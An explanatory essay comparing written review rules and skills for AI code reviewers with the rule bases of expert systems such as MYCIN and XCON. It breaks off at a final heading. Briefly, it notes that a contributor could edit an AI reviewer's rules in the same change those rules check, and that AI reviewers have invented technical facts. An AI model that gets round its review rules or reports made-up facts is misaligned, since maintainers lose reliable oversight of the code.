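# Crowdsourced Domain Rules for AI Reviewers and the Record of Expert Systems

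## How written rules steer an AI reviewer, and what expert systems were

An AI reviewer is a language-model system that reads a piece of work, such as a code change, a scientific paper or a product proposal, and reports problems or a verdict. Many AI reviewers work from review guidance, which can be rules, prompts, checklists or skills written by people who know the field. Companies write some of it for their own use, and volunteers and outside experts write some too. The expert systems of the 1970s to the 1990s also ran on rules that came from experts. They have a reputation for failing on unfamiliar cases, being expensive to maintain and depending on experts who struggled to explain what they knew. It is an open question how much of that reputation should carry over to the new guidance.

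In one example, a volunteer maintains the part of an open-source project that sends notifications to other programs. The volunteer writes a few lines for the project's AI reviewer, telling it to look for changes that would break outside programs, including changes to any notification whose name begins with `rawResponseItem`, even though the project still marks those as experimental. Later, a contributor tidying the code renames `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`. Only one line changes and the code still compiles, so a reviewer who saw only the change could easily approve it. The AI reviewer also has the volunteer's instructions, and it reports that other programs listen for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. It suggests keeping the name or adding a second, compatible event.

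The rule is real, though the volunteer is invented. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes the rule, which OpenAI's team wrote in the repository of Codex, the company's coding agent, to protect a related product. Volunteers write similar guides for the Linux kernel.

### How guidance reaches the model

A language model's output depends on its training and its context window, the text that the surrounding software supplies for a given run. Review guidance has no effect until the software adds it to that window.

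A project keeps its instruction files alongside its code, and the review service loads them every time it runs. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes two such files. `REVIEW.md` holds instructions for reviewing alone. The service pastes it word for word into the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the task) of every agent that takes part in the review, where it overrides the default guidance. `CLAUDE.md` holds general project instructions, which the reviewer treats as background. By default, it reports new violations of them only as minor points. A `CLAUDE.md` file in a subfolder applies only to files under that subfolder. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes a similar arrangement, in which Codex applies the guidance in the `AGENTS.md` file closest to each changed file. Copilot code review, the AI reviewer of the code-hosting company GitHub, began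 to read a repository's main `AGENTS.md` in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). It also accepts one instruction file for the whole repository and others that name the paths they cover.

Loading all the guidance every time can make individual rules less effective. Anthropic warns that a long `REVIEW.md` dilutes the rules that matter most. GitHub suggests a limit of about 1,000 lines per file and cautions that Copilot may overlook instructions in very long files and may not follow every instruction every time. GitHub's documentation also says that Copilot reads its guidance from the branch that contains the proposed change. This lets a maintainer try out a new rule before adopting it, but it also lets a contributor edit the rules in the same submission those rules are supposed to check.

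Skills are an attempt to get around the length problem. A skill is a folder with an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. According to *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026), Anthropic introduced the format and published it as an open specification, which several agent tools now support. Agent Skills' *Specification* sets out three stages of loading. At startup the software loads only the name and description of each installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The description can run to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the full `SKILL.md`, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the scripts and reference documents only if the task requires them. According to Anthropic, in its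 coding agent, Claude Code, the text of a loaded skill stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. GitHub announced in July that all paying users could also add skills to Copilot code review (*Copilot code review*, 2026).

The model normally judges whether a task matches a skill's description. *Building an internal agent* describes how engineers at the company Imprint added skills to their own software. The software inserts the list of descriptions into the system prompt and gives the model a tool that loads a whole file, and the model decides when to use the tool. An excellent rule with a vague description may therefore never reach the review. The software can also prevent a skill from loading. Crosley reports in *The Skills My Agent Could Not See* that he had 84 skills installed and found by accident that five were reaching the model as bare names. The descriptions had to fit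 within a shared character limit, and the software had dropped five of them without warning, so those five skills could not load automatically.

### How an expert system worked

An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules from human experts. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, gives first place to DENDRAL, which a Stanford team built in the 1960s and 1970s to work out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer data. Later systems typically kept their rules in a rule base, separate from the inference engine that applied them. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, treats this separation as a key feature of the technology. The engine contained no knowledge of medicine or geology, so in principle a company could correct the system's behaviour by editing only the rules. A skill and the model that reads it are related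 in much the same way as the rule base and the engine.

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called R1 to check and complete customers' orders. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives one of R1's rules in near-English: if the current job is to fit circuit boards of a certain type into a box, the program has already chosen which board to try, and some further conditions hold, then it next checks whether the panel has space for a multiplexer.

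The engine kept a store of current facts. On each cycle it compared the rules with the facts, chose a rule whose conditions all held and carried out its action. This changed the facts, so other rules might apply, and the cycle began again. Engineers call this forward chaining. Other systems used backward chaining, which starts from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection in a patient. The engine looks for rules that would establish the conclusion, then tries to confirm their conditions through further rules or by asking the user. Both methods depend on conditions that somebody has written out in advance.

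Knowledge engineers specialized in interviewing experts and turning their answers into rules. Bobrow and colleagues describe the procedure. The engineer gathers five to ten test cases and watches an expert solve them, because watching reveals more of the real process than asking the expert to describe it. The engineer then drafts the process in semi-formal language and follows the draft to work through the cases, while the expert points out missing or wrong steps. This makes the terms more precise and reveals exceptions to rules that had looked simple. After several rounds, the engineer brings in other experts.

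This took a lot of work. For Pride, a system that helped Xerox engineers design the paper path in copiers, the team produced a document of more than 20 dense pages, with over 100 pages of appendixes, before anyone wrote code. Problems could also go unnoticed. The builders of the Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements from oil wells, learned late in the project that their first expert worked in a very different style from a number of others in the field. Bobrow and colleagues thought that experts could not be expected to act as their own knowledge engineers, but the author of a skill often has no interviewer and has to do so.

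### One rule, two readers

Pride makes a good point of comparison because part of its job was reviewing. It checked engineers' designs against a set of constraints, and in one test it found flaws in a design, helped to locate their source and proposed an alternative. One of its simpler constraints concerns a pair of rollers that moves the paper: a driver, which a motor turns, and an idler, which turns freely against it. In simplified form:

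```
IF    idler width > 50 mm
AND   NOT (idler width > 1.2 × driver width)
THEN  report a violation
      advise: widen the idler, or narrow the driver
```

As a sentence in a skill, the same knowledge might read:

> If a design has an idler wider than 50 mm, check that it is more than 1.2 times as wide as its driver; if not, suggest a wider idler or a narrower driver.

If a design has a 60 mm idler and a 55 mm driver, both readers should report a problem, because the idler would have to be wider than 66 mm. If a designer then replaces the idler with two 30 mm idlers side by side, an arrangement the rule does not mention, the engine compares 30 with 50, finds that the first condition fails and reports nothing. The design passes, and the user sees no warning, just as with a good design.

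The language model's response is harder to predict. It might treat the two rollers as one 60 mm idler and apply the ratio, or point out that the rule does not clearly cover this arrangement. It might apply the ratio to each small roller and report a problem that does not exist (a false positive). Or it might pass the design, then respond differently on the next run. The right answer depends on why the ratio exists, which neither version of the rule explains. Unlike the engine, a model could use that reason if the author supplied it.

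An expert system's engine had one clear advantage over a language model, because it could apply a rule the same way every time the rule's conditions held. A language model can miss a rule that plainly covers the case, so Destefanis recommends behavioural evaluation for skills (running them on tasks and judging the results) instead of the deterministic tests that suit ordinary software.

### The charges and the two expectations

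The charge of brittleness is that expert systems gave confident but wrong answers in cases their rule writers had not foreseen. The charge of maintenance decay is that rules became wrong as the world changed, or grew too entangled for anyone to change safely. The charge about elicitation is that experts found it hard to state what they knew in a form that other people or a machine could use.

Senator's history includes all three, but it also gives causes of the 1980s collapse that had little to do with rules. Enthusiasts promised too much. General-purpose workstations overtook the expensive specialized machines. Some systems automated a task, such as diagnosis, that makes up only a small part of a professional's day. The industry's collapse is therefore weaker evidence against written rules than the records of individual systems are.

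One view is that written rules fail in the same way whoever reads them, because the trouble lies in the text and in the people around it. A skill, like an expert system's rule base, omits cases its author did not foresee and habits the expert never put into words, and an outdated instruction stays outdated however well the reader understands it. Early data on skills give this view some support. Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, compared real `SKILL.md` files with recommendations from 29 sources and found that over 99% departed from at least one recommendation and that the flaws rarely disappeared in later versions. Such departures do not necessarily cause bad reviews, so the 99% figure alone is weak evidence. The persistence of the flaws is more worrying, since it suggests that few authors repair their files later.

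Others expect a model that can interpret rules and read the underlying material to avoid the old failures. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly emphasises that a machine can now read an expert's written procedure, run the accompanying scripts and judge which to run next. Such a machine could, in principle, notice when a rule does not fit the code it is reviewing. It could also help keep the rules current, and Anthropic's reviewer already flags code changes that make a statement in `CLAUDE.md` outdated. Eliciting rules from experts may also take less effort, because they can write in plain prose or have software draw on material they have already produced. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO), includes an instructor's account of using several AI tools to turn thirty video lectures on scientific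 writing into a skill for reviewing manuscripts. However, O'Reilly judges most current skills to be "closer to the manual than to the master".

Another objection applies to both views. The programmer Steve Yegge told O'Reilly that "Skills are a bet against the bitter lesson", referring to Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power keep beating attempts to encode human knowledge. The software company exe.dev says people should delete most skills and instruction files because they now get in the way. If that is right, a strong model avoids the failures of expert systems mainly because it doesn't need the rules. The argument seems weaker for facts that no model could infer, such as which outside programs listen for a notification.

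In Srikanth's results from OpenAI's main test suite, versions of the reviewer with rules found 98% of the problems the rules covered, and the version without rules found 58.3%. That is a large gain, but the suite consisted of known violations and safe counterexamples, so it measured performance on cases that somebody had thought of. Because the model caught more than half of the problems without any rules, a fair test of guidance has to include the same model working without it.

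Brittleness is best tested on cases that the rule's author did not have in mind. Errors that a model makes there with the guidance, but would not make unaided, would support the pessimistic view. The hopeful view gains support if the model ignores the ill-fitting rule and works from the code. Maintenance takes longer to judge. It could be measured by how many wrong findings year-old, unrevised guidance causes on current work, and how many hours people spend preventing them. Elicitation could be tested by comparing a skill's findings with its author's own reviews of the same material. A close match would favour the hopeful view, while misses concentrated on things the author catches by habit would mean that the elicitation bottleneck remains.

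Better reading does not, however, settle who maintains the rules. Most expert systems had paid maintainers. Digital Equipment Corporation put more than 50 person-years into developing R1 after its first prototype, and made a specific person responsible for fixing each type of error. Even so, Bobrow and colleagues called the cost of maintenance "still high", though well worth paying. Xerox was creating a support group for Pride. Shared review guidance often has no such staff. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source body, keeps a skill for reviewing incoming changes on its contributor site, intended for both humans and agents. Public registries already list tens of thousands of skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) presents skills as a promising way for experts to record their tacit know-how, but also notes that manual curation is slow to grow and maintain. Corporate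 expert systems offer little evidence on how rules fare when volunteers maintain them. The volunteer-run filter lists that block web advertising and spam are closer precedents.

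## MYCIN: rules that failed outside their domain

MYCIN was a 1970s Stanford program that advised physicians on antibiotics, first for blood infections and later also for meningitis. It is a good test of the claim that expert systems are brittle, because specialists graded its advice on the kind of patient it was designed for, and two researchers explained why it would go wrong on others.

A consultation was a typed interview. MYCIN asked about the patient, the symptoms and the laboratory results, then listed the organisms worth treating and recommended a drug and a dose. The rule base grew to about 500 rules, according to van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. A typical one identifies a bacterium from its reaction to a dye (the gram stain), its shape and its ability to grow without oxygen:

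```
IF    the gram stain of the organism is negative
AND   the organism is rod-shaped
AND   the organism is anaerobic
THEN  there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides
```

### Working backwards from a goal

MYCIN used backward chaining. Given a goal such as identifying an organism, it tried every rule relevant to that goal. When it could not determine from its other rules whether a rule's condition was true, it prompted the physician for the answer, and it skipped the rule if the physician did not know.

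Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, reproduces a consultation about a patient with meningitis. MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The physician can type WHY several times to see the chain of goals behind the question. The answer helps determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, which in turn helps determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids. Steroids matter because another rule links them to meningitis caused by *E. coli* and two other bacteria. The physician answers no, so MYCIN concludes that the patient has not had steroids and that the steroids rule does not apply.

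Few medical rules are certain, so most conclusions carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). If a rule's conditions were themselves in doubt, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of its weakest condition. If two rules bore on the same conclusion, with factors X and Y, it combined them. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the project, gives the formula in use from about 1977:

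```
both positive:    X + Y × (1 − X)
opposite signs:   (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|))
both negative:    apply the first line to −X and −Y, then reverse the sign
```

Suppose a patient is taking steroids and has a very low white blood cell count. The steroids rule supports *E. coli* at 0.4, and a separate rule about white cells supports it at 0.75. Together they give 0.4 + 0.75 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.85. If a third rule counted against *E. coli* at −0.5, the total would fall to (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7.

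The arithmetic treats the first two rules as separate evidence, although both work through a weakened immune system. Clancey, then a student on the project, raised a related worry in a 1976 message that the chapter reprints. He wrote that many small scores could add up to a conclusion even when the findings made no sense together, whereas a physician would ask why anyone had given this patient steroids. Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended a replacement based on probability theory in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*.

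The exact numbers mattered little. In 1979 Clancey and a colleague, Greg Cooper, reran ten test cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. The recommended therapy stayed the same in all ten cases when they allowed only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and changed in three when they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1. The therapy probably changed so rarely because one drug often covers several organisms, so a somewhat different diagnosis could lead to the same prescription.

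### The blinded evaluation

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with nine human prescribers on ten patients with meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose difficult cases from a county hospital's records, making sure to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, a fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same written summaries. The tenth prescription for each patient was the treatment the hospital had given.

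Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, which came in random order and a standard format. They did not know a computer had produced some of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist judged it either equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by a majority (of 10) | Cases with a treatable pathogen left uncovered |
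|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members | 34 to 50 each (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the most ratings of "acceptable", but only two more than the best faculty member, and it tied with the actual treatment on majority approval. It also prescribed fewer drugs than the treating physicians. They used two or three drugs in eight cases, and Yu and colleagues judged that one drug or none would have been enough in six of them. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the specialists wanted two drugs.

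Ten cases are too few to rank MYCIN above the faculty, but they are decent evidence that it could match specialists on meningitis. Yu and colleagues partly attributed this to thoroughness, since the program always checked for the rare diseases in its rule base. However, every patient in the test had meningitis, so the results don't show how MYCIN would handle a patient who had something else. OpenAI's test suite for its review rules has a similar limit.

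### The cholera patient

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, explained that such programs were "brittle" in that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually gave no sign of having reached their limits.

In McCarthy's example, MYCIN is told that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before the course ended, because MYCIN's advice doesn't include replacing fluids.

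*Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, traces the omission to the form of the rules, each of which linked facts about the patient to a recommended treatment. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered the treatments' effects, but the program did not predict them. It therefore could not infer that the patient would keep losing fluid while the antibiotic was killing the bacteria.

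MYCIN failed more safely on organisms that were missing from its vocabulary. Scientists came to understand *Legionella*, the cause of Legionnaires' disease, only after the team had finished the program. When a user typed the name of such a new bacterium, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response", so the user could see that it could not help. The cholera case was more dangerous because the program accepted the organism's name and gave a normal-looking answer.

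McCarthy did not think this made MYCIN useless. A physician would know to treat the diarrhoea, and he considered it an open question whether a program in such a narrow field needed common sense of its own. Experts in the area disagreed about whether doctors could safely buy it. Some would have accepted a version that somebody kept up to date, while others thought it fit only for experiments because it could not detect its own limitations. It had not gone into production use. The physician's judgment was the main safeguard, and people lose much of that protection when they use an AI reviewer for expertise they lack.

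### The reason missing from the tetracycline rule

Clancey found the same weakness while building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule says not to prescribe tetracycline to patients under 8. The drug settles in developing bones and discolours the permanent teeth, but the rule base contained neither fact, so GUIDON could not explain the rule to students. A user who typed WHY could see which rule MYCIN was applying and which goal it served, but could not learn why the rule was correct.

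Leaving out the reason did no harm for most patients. The drug affects the teeth the same way every time, so an expert doesn't need to reason through it. The reason matters when a child has an infection that could be fatal. Clancey pointed out that tetracycline won't kill the child, so a physician who understands the rule may decide to break it, a decision MYCIN had no basis for making.

Other rules had similar gaps. Wallis and Shortliffe describe one that pairs two antibiotics, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside, but omits the fact that they reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Someone trying to cut unnecessary antibiotics could easily remove one of the two from the rule.

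A rule could also fail when circumstances changed. Clancey recalls an outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area of a form of meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Freak winds had carried the organism to the Bay Area, so people caught it without travelling. Physicians could understand the outbreak because they knew how the disease reached people, but MYCIN's rules contained no model of this.

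### A model that supplies its own reason

The analogy with MYCIN is weak for rules with well-known reasons. A language model's medical training text very probably includes the link between tetracycline and stained teeth. Given only the rule, the model could supply the reason and identify when a dangerous infection outweighs the risk of staining. It would probably also mention fluids if asked how to treat cholera.

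It is stronger for rules with local reasons, such as OpenAI's rule protecting the `rawResponseItem` notifications in Codex. A model given the rule without its reason might infer that the aim was consistent naming. It would then flag a change that renamed one notification but pass a change that renamed all of them, even though the second change would do more damage.

Users could easily notice when MYCIN lacked a reason for a rule, because the program had nothing to print. A language model will usually offer a reason when asked, but the user may be unable to tell whether it is the reason the rule's author had. AI reviewers of Linux kernel code have invented technical facts where the guidance was thin, and controlled tests have found that badly matched skills can do harm.

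A wrong reason can go unnoticed for years if it leads to the right answer in ordinary cases. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but Clancey notes that it still works as a memory aid. It could dangerously mislead someone who reasons from it about an unfamiliar case.

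The guidance itself could also reproduce the cholera failure. Suppose a hospital's AI reviewer has a skill that tells it to check antibiotic orders for the drug, the dose and the patient's age, and to report nothing else. An order of tetracycline for an adult with cholera could pass every check. The model may well be able to recognize that the patient needs fluids, but the skill tells it not to report that. A report of "no problems found" would then be as misleading as MYCIN's prescription.

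### Writing down the reason and the scope

These cases suggest that a rule should usually carry a short reason and a statement of what it covers. As an illustration of form only, the tetracycline rule might become:

> Flag tetracycline for any patient under 8, because it settles in developing bone and discolours the permanent teeth. If the infection is life-threatening and the alternatives are worse, report the conflict and leave the decision to the physician. This check covers only the choice of antibiotic. If the plan lacks other urgent treatment, such as fluids, report that separately.

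The reason for a rule need not go very deep. Clancey observed that a full explanation of this rule soon reaches chemical bonding theory, but most people are satisfied once they hear about the teeth. Because individual rules have less effect in long files, authors should prioritize reasons that a model could not find elsewhere.

Getting the true reason for a rule may be difficult. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. An author under pressure to fill in a "reason" field could invent one as easily as a model could. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, came to see such justifications as open to revision and suggested that they record what went wrong when the previous version was used. An author can often remember the incident that led to a rule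 more reliably than the theory behind it.

A rule's scope needs to be described without trying to list every condition. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows that MYCIN's optional opening instructions assumed the user had a patient who might have an infection, a description that fits a cholera patient. But trying to list every condition creates a different problem. Clancey warned in 1993 that a program may fail to apply a general rule where it is relevant once somebody has replaced it with exact conditions.

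McCarthy's lecture offers a workable middle course. People leave the normal case unstated and mention the exceptions that matter. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, a customer who orders a bird cage can refuse to pay if it has no top, even though nobody mentioned that the bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and doesn't need a top, the customer should have said so. A language model shares many of the same expectations, so whoever writes a skill can concentrate on the exceptions. For the Codex rule, the important exception is that the names need protection even though the project marks them as experimental.

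A model given the reason for a rule may wrongly decide that the reason does not apply and excuse a real violation. The example above therefore has the reviewer report a conflict instead of settling it. Neither McCarthy nor Clancey measured whether stated reasons improve decisions, so this advice is based on argument. A direct test would compare the same model's results on ordinary cases and on exceptions when it is given no rule, the bare rule, and the rule with its reason.

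The case for recording reasons is stronger for maintenance. Clancey found that people other than the original authors had difficulty modifying MYCIN's rules. Reorganizing the rules for a successor program, NEOMYCIN, took many hours of consultation with those authors to work out what the rules were for. Even when Clancey recalled the tetracycline rule in 1993, he gave a different age limit, 7. A maintainer who finds both numbers and knows that the rule is meant to protect teeth at least knows what to look up.

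## XCON: a rule base in which half the rules changed every year

R1 offers much more evidence than MYCIN about how much work it takes to keep rules correct as the world changes. MYCIN offers little because it never reached routine use. Digital Equipment Corporation began using R1 in its factories in January 1980, later renamed it XCON, and relied on it for years while engineers found its rules harder and harder to change.

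Digital let customers choose their own combination of parts, so most computers it sold were one of a kind. Some orders contained parts that would not work together, and about a fifth lacked something essential. Technical editors checked every order by hand and drew up instructions for the assemblers, which slowed production. Digital had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for the job before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University offered to try rules. The first computer that R1 covered, the VAX-11/780, had about 420 possible components, each with roughly eight properties that mattered.

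McDermott (1980) concluded in *R1* that refining and extending the knowledge in such a system was "quite easy". But Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes the XCON prototype, which took about three person-months to build and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, but the number of rules tripled over the next five months. Special situations turned out to need twice as many rules as the basic task.

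Experts supplied much of this knowledge only when they saw R1 make a mistake. McDermott could then write one rule to correct the error and several more for related situations the expert had recalled. For two parts of the task, he wrote fixed procedures instead of rules because the experts swore, wrongly, that they had already explained everything.

Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, takes up the story from Digital's side.

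| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Version that Digital tested and began to use in 1980 | McDermott |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Complete rewrite | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New abilities and corrections | McDermott |
| Around 1981 | about 1,000 | Digital's engineers take over maintenance | Polit |
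| 1984 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 computers made in the United States | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital is writing a successor | Soloway and colleagues |

In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of them involved finer detail than people normally worked out. Digital expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right soon afterwards. Instead, between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

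The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, input mistakes, and confusion by the person reporting. The first three were faults in R1 itself. If each report concerned one problem, those faults affected about 24% of orders, about the same rate as 12 mistakes in 50. Correcting the mistakes from the test had apparently done little to improve R1's performance on orders the experts had not seen, although orders had also become more complex. McDermott attributed this to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

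### Why adding a rule was easy and changing one was not

Early experience supported McDermott's optimism about adding rules. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that R1 was less useful than it could be because it added missing parts to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, since this was one of the main reasons for building it. The factories assembled whatever they could from an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest. The team therefore made R1 configure such orders a second time, leaving out any component that depended on a missing part. The change took less than a person-month and about 50 new rules. About 100 more rules let customers set special requirements. Both additions left the existing rules almost unchanged.

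Two of R1's rules for installing power supplies show why this worked. In simplified form:

```
GENERAL
IF    a module is in a cabinet, in a known position
AND   the cabinet has space for the module's power supply
AND   a power supply is available
THEN  install the power supply

SPECIAL
IF    all the conditions above hold
AND   the module is a unibus adaptor
AND   an H7101 regulator is available
THEN  install the power supply and the regulator
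```

A unibus adaptor connects the computer to peripheral devices, and its power supply needs a particular regulator. When R1 reaches an adaptor and has the power supply and the regulator available, the conditions of both rules hold. If one rule matches all the facts that another matches and at least one more, the engine always chooses the rule with more facts. SPECIAL also matches the regulator, so it runs first. It uses up the power supply and the space, so GENERAL no longer applies to that adaptor.

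This makes exceptions easy to add. If Digital introduced a module that needed a different regulator, an engineer could write another special rule without changing GENERAL.

Changing GENERAL is riskier. Suppose an engineer adds the sensible condition that the power supply must match the voltage recorded for the order. GENERAL now matches the recorded voltage, which SPECIAL does not. Neither rule's facts include all of the other's, so the engine no longer has this reason to prefer SPECIAL and must choose in some other way. If it chooses GENERAL, the adaptor gets a power supply without a regulator, even though the engineer never edited SPECIAL.

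To avoid this, the engineer would have to find every rule that relied on GENERAL being the less specific one, and R1's rules did not record such relationships. The rules were grouped by small parts of the task, and in 1980 a group averaged only about eight rules, so a careful engineer could read all the rules in one. But many groups also relied on earlier groups having finished certain work, so a change to one group could cause problems in a much later one.

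Instructions for a language model can interact too. Suppose a project's review guidance is to report any renamed notification, and another volunteer later adds an instruction to ignore names in experimental code. Both instructions cover the `rawResponseItem` notifications in Codex. R1's engine had a fixed policy for such conflicts, so adding a more specific rule was usually safe. A language model has no comparable guarantee, so even an addition can weaken an older rule. Unlike R1's engine, though, a language model can point out the conflict if somebody asks it to check.

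### What growth did to the rules

By 1981 McDermott had qualified the claim that extension was easy. Translating the old rules directly into OPS5, a new version of the rule language, would have taken a few weeks. McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program instead, because many of its rules were redundant or did easy things the hard way. The rewrite took about four person-months and cut the rule base from 750 rules to 500, even though the new program could do more.

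About 100 of the old rules checked whether R1 had finished part of the task, and these checks turned out to be unnecessary. Another 50 looked up information that the new version could fetch once and keep. The team eliminated about 150 more by merging duplicates, replacing groups of narrow rules with general ones, and simplifying the method. They then added about 50 rules.

McDermott concluded that a program of this kind had to grow piece by piece, because experts revealed what they knew only gradually. But this piecemeal growth probably made the rules "convoluted" and harder for people to understand, and he expected R1 to need more than one rewrite. Ripple-down rules, a method developed from work on a medical expert system, later kept the effort of adding rules low by controlling where each new rule could apply.

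By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, so changing half of them meant 3,100 changes a year, or about 12 every working day. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues similarly estimate in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. They found nearly the same rate for some of the telephone equipment that their own program, PROSE, configured for AT&T.

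That similarity suggests that most of the changes came from the products. Any description of Digital's computers would have needed constant updating, however well written. XCON therefore had two maintenance problems that made each other worse. New products forced engineers to edit the rules, and the tangle of rules made each edit difficult.

AT&T tried to reduce the second part by stating facts about its products separately from the procedure for using them. For example, two kinds of circuit pack shared the seven slots on one type of shelf, so the knowledge base limited the number of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. PROSE could use the same constraint to design a shelf or to check a design a customer had submitted. The software also flagged many contradictions as soon as an engineer entered them. Wright and colleagues report that this consistency checking greatly helped maintenance,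 although they were judging their own system from experience.

R1 had a partial version of this separation from the start, since it kept component descriptions in a database outside the rules. People needed special training to edit the rules but not to maintain the database. Review guidance could use the same separation. If a skill refers to a list of protected notification names instead of repeating the names in several instructions, a volunteer can update the list without understanding the rest of the skill.

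### The handover to Digital's engineers

The first version of XCON that Digital received could configure many orders but was not yet dependable. Digital set up a group to correct and extend it. According to McDermott, the group had 12 posts: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain and develop the program, and three to work out how other departments should use it.

Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, says the group needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Most members were engineers with no expertise in AI, and none knew the language of the original rules. McDermott reports that new maintainers needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5. The two accounts are compatible, because learning a language is only part of learning to maintain a large program written in it.

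The problem came up again with XSEL, a second system designed by Carnegie Mellon, which helped sales staff put together orders for XCON to check. XCON's maintainers had no time to look after XSEL, so Digital had to train more people. This persuaded the company to set up a formal programme, with a 14-week introductory course in AI followed by a nine-month apprenticeship at a university or in one of Digital's own AI groups. The programme aimed to produce people who could support existing systems, not researchers.

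Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and that a system would quickly become obsolete without it. He considered the handover more important than the technical achievement because it showed that an industrial company could keep such a system running.

Much of this training would be unnecessary for a skill, because its maintainers can already read and write the language of the rules. They still have to learn why the rules exist and how they fit together. According to Wright and colleagues, Digital's product knowledge was so complex that XCON's maintainers had to specialize. A plain-English skill could make this difficulty less obvious, since a newcomer can edit a sentence on the first day without knowing what else depends on it.

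### RIME and its assessment

To address the maintenance problem, Digital began to rewrite XCON in RIME, a new rule-based language. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the problem a "nightmare". They say a major cause of such difficulties in large rule bases is that rule writers usually didn't specify what function each rule performed, so other people struggled to understand and modify it.

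The older language, OPS, let engineers put any rule anywhere in the rule base. R1's rules were grouped only because McDermott had written a condition into each one naming its part of the task. Bachant (1988), in *RIME*, presents the new approach as a programming methodology, a disciplined way to design and build a system. According to Wright and colleagues, the main restriction to come out of this work was that engineers had to divide the rules into modules, so that each maintainer could concentrate on part of the product range. In principle, someone changing a module would then have fewer other rules to consider.

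The 1987 assessment is weak evidence that this worked. Digital was still writing the new version when Soloway and colleagues evaluated its potential to be easier to maintain. A convincing test would have compared the hours spent and errors introduced in maintaining the old and new versions over several years of product changes. The assessment was also not independent, because Bachant, who wrote about the language, took part in it. It does establish the size of the problem, and that Digital considered it serious enough to justify a new language and a rewrite.

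A year later, XCON was in daily use and performing well, but Bachant still described people's understanding of its task as incomplete, at least for designing a tool to collect such knowledge from experts.

Yen and colleagues proposed a different remedy. Each rule would name the operation it was meant to perform, separate entries would describe the methods for performing it, and the author would state explicitly how the program should choose among those methods. They demonstrated this on small examples, not on a system of XCON's size. Still, an author of review guidance can easily do something similar by saying which instruction takes priority if two conflict.

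### Was it worth the cost?

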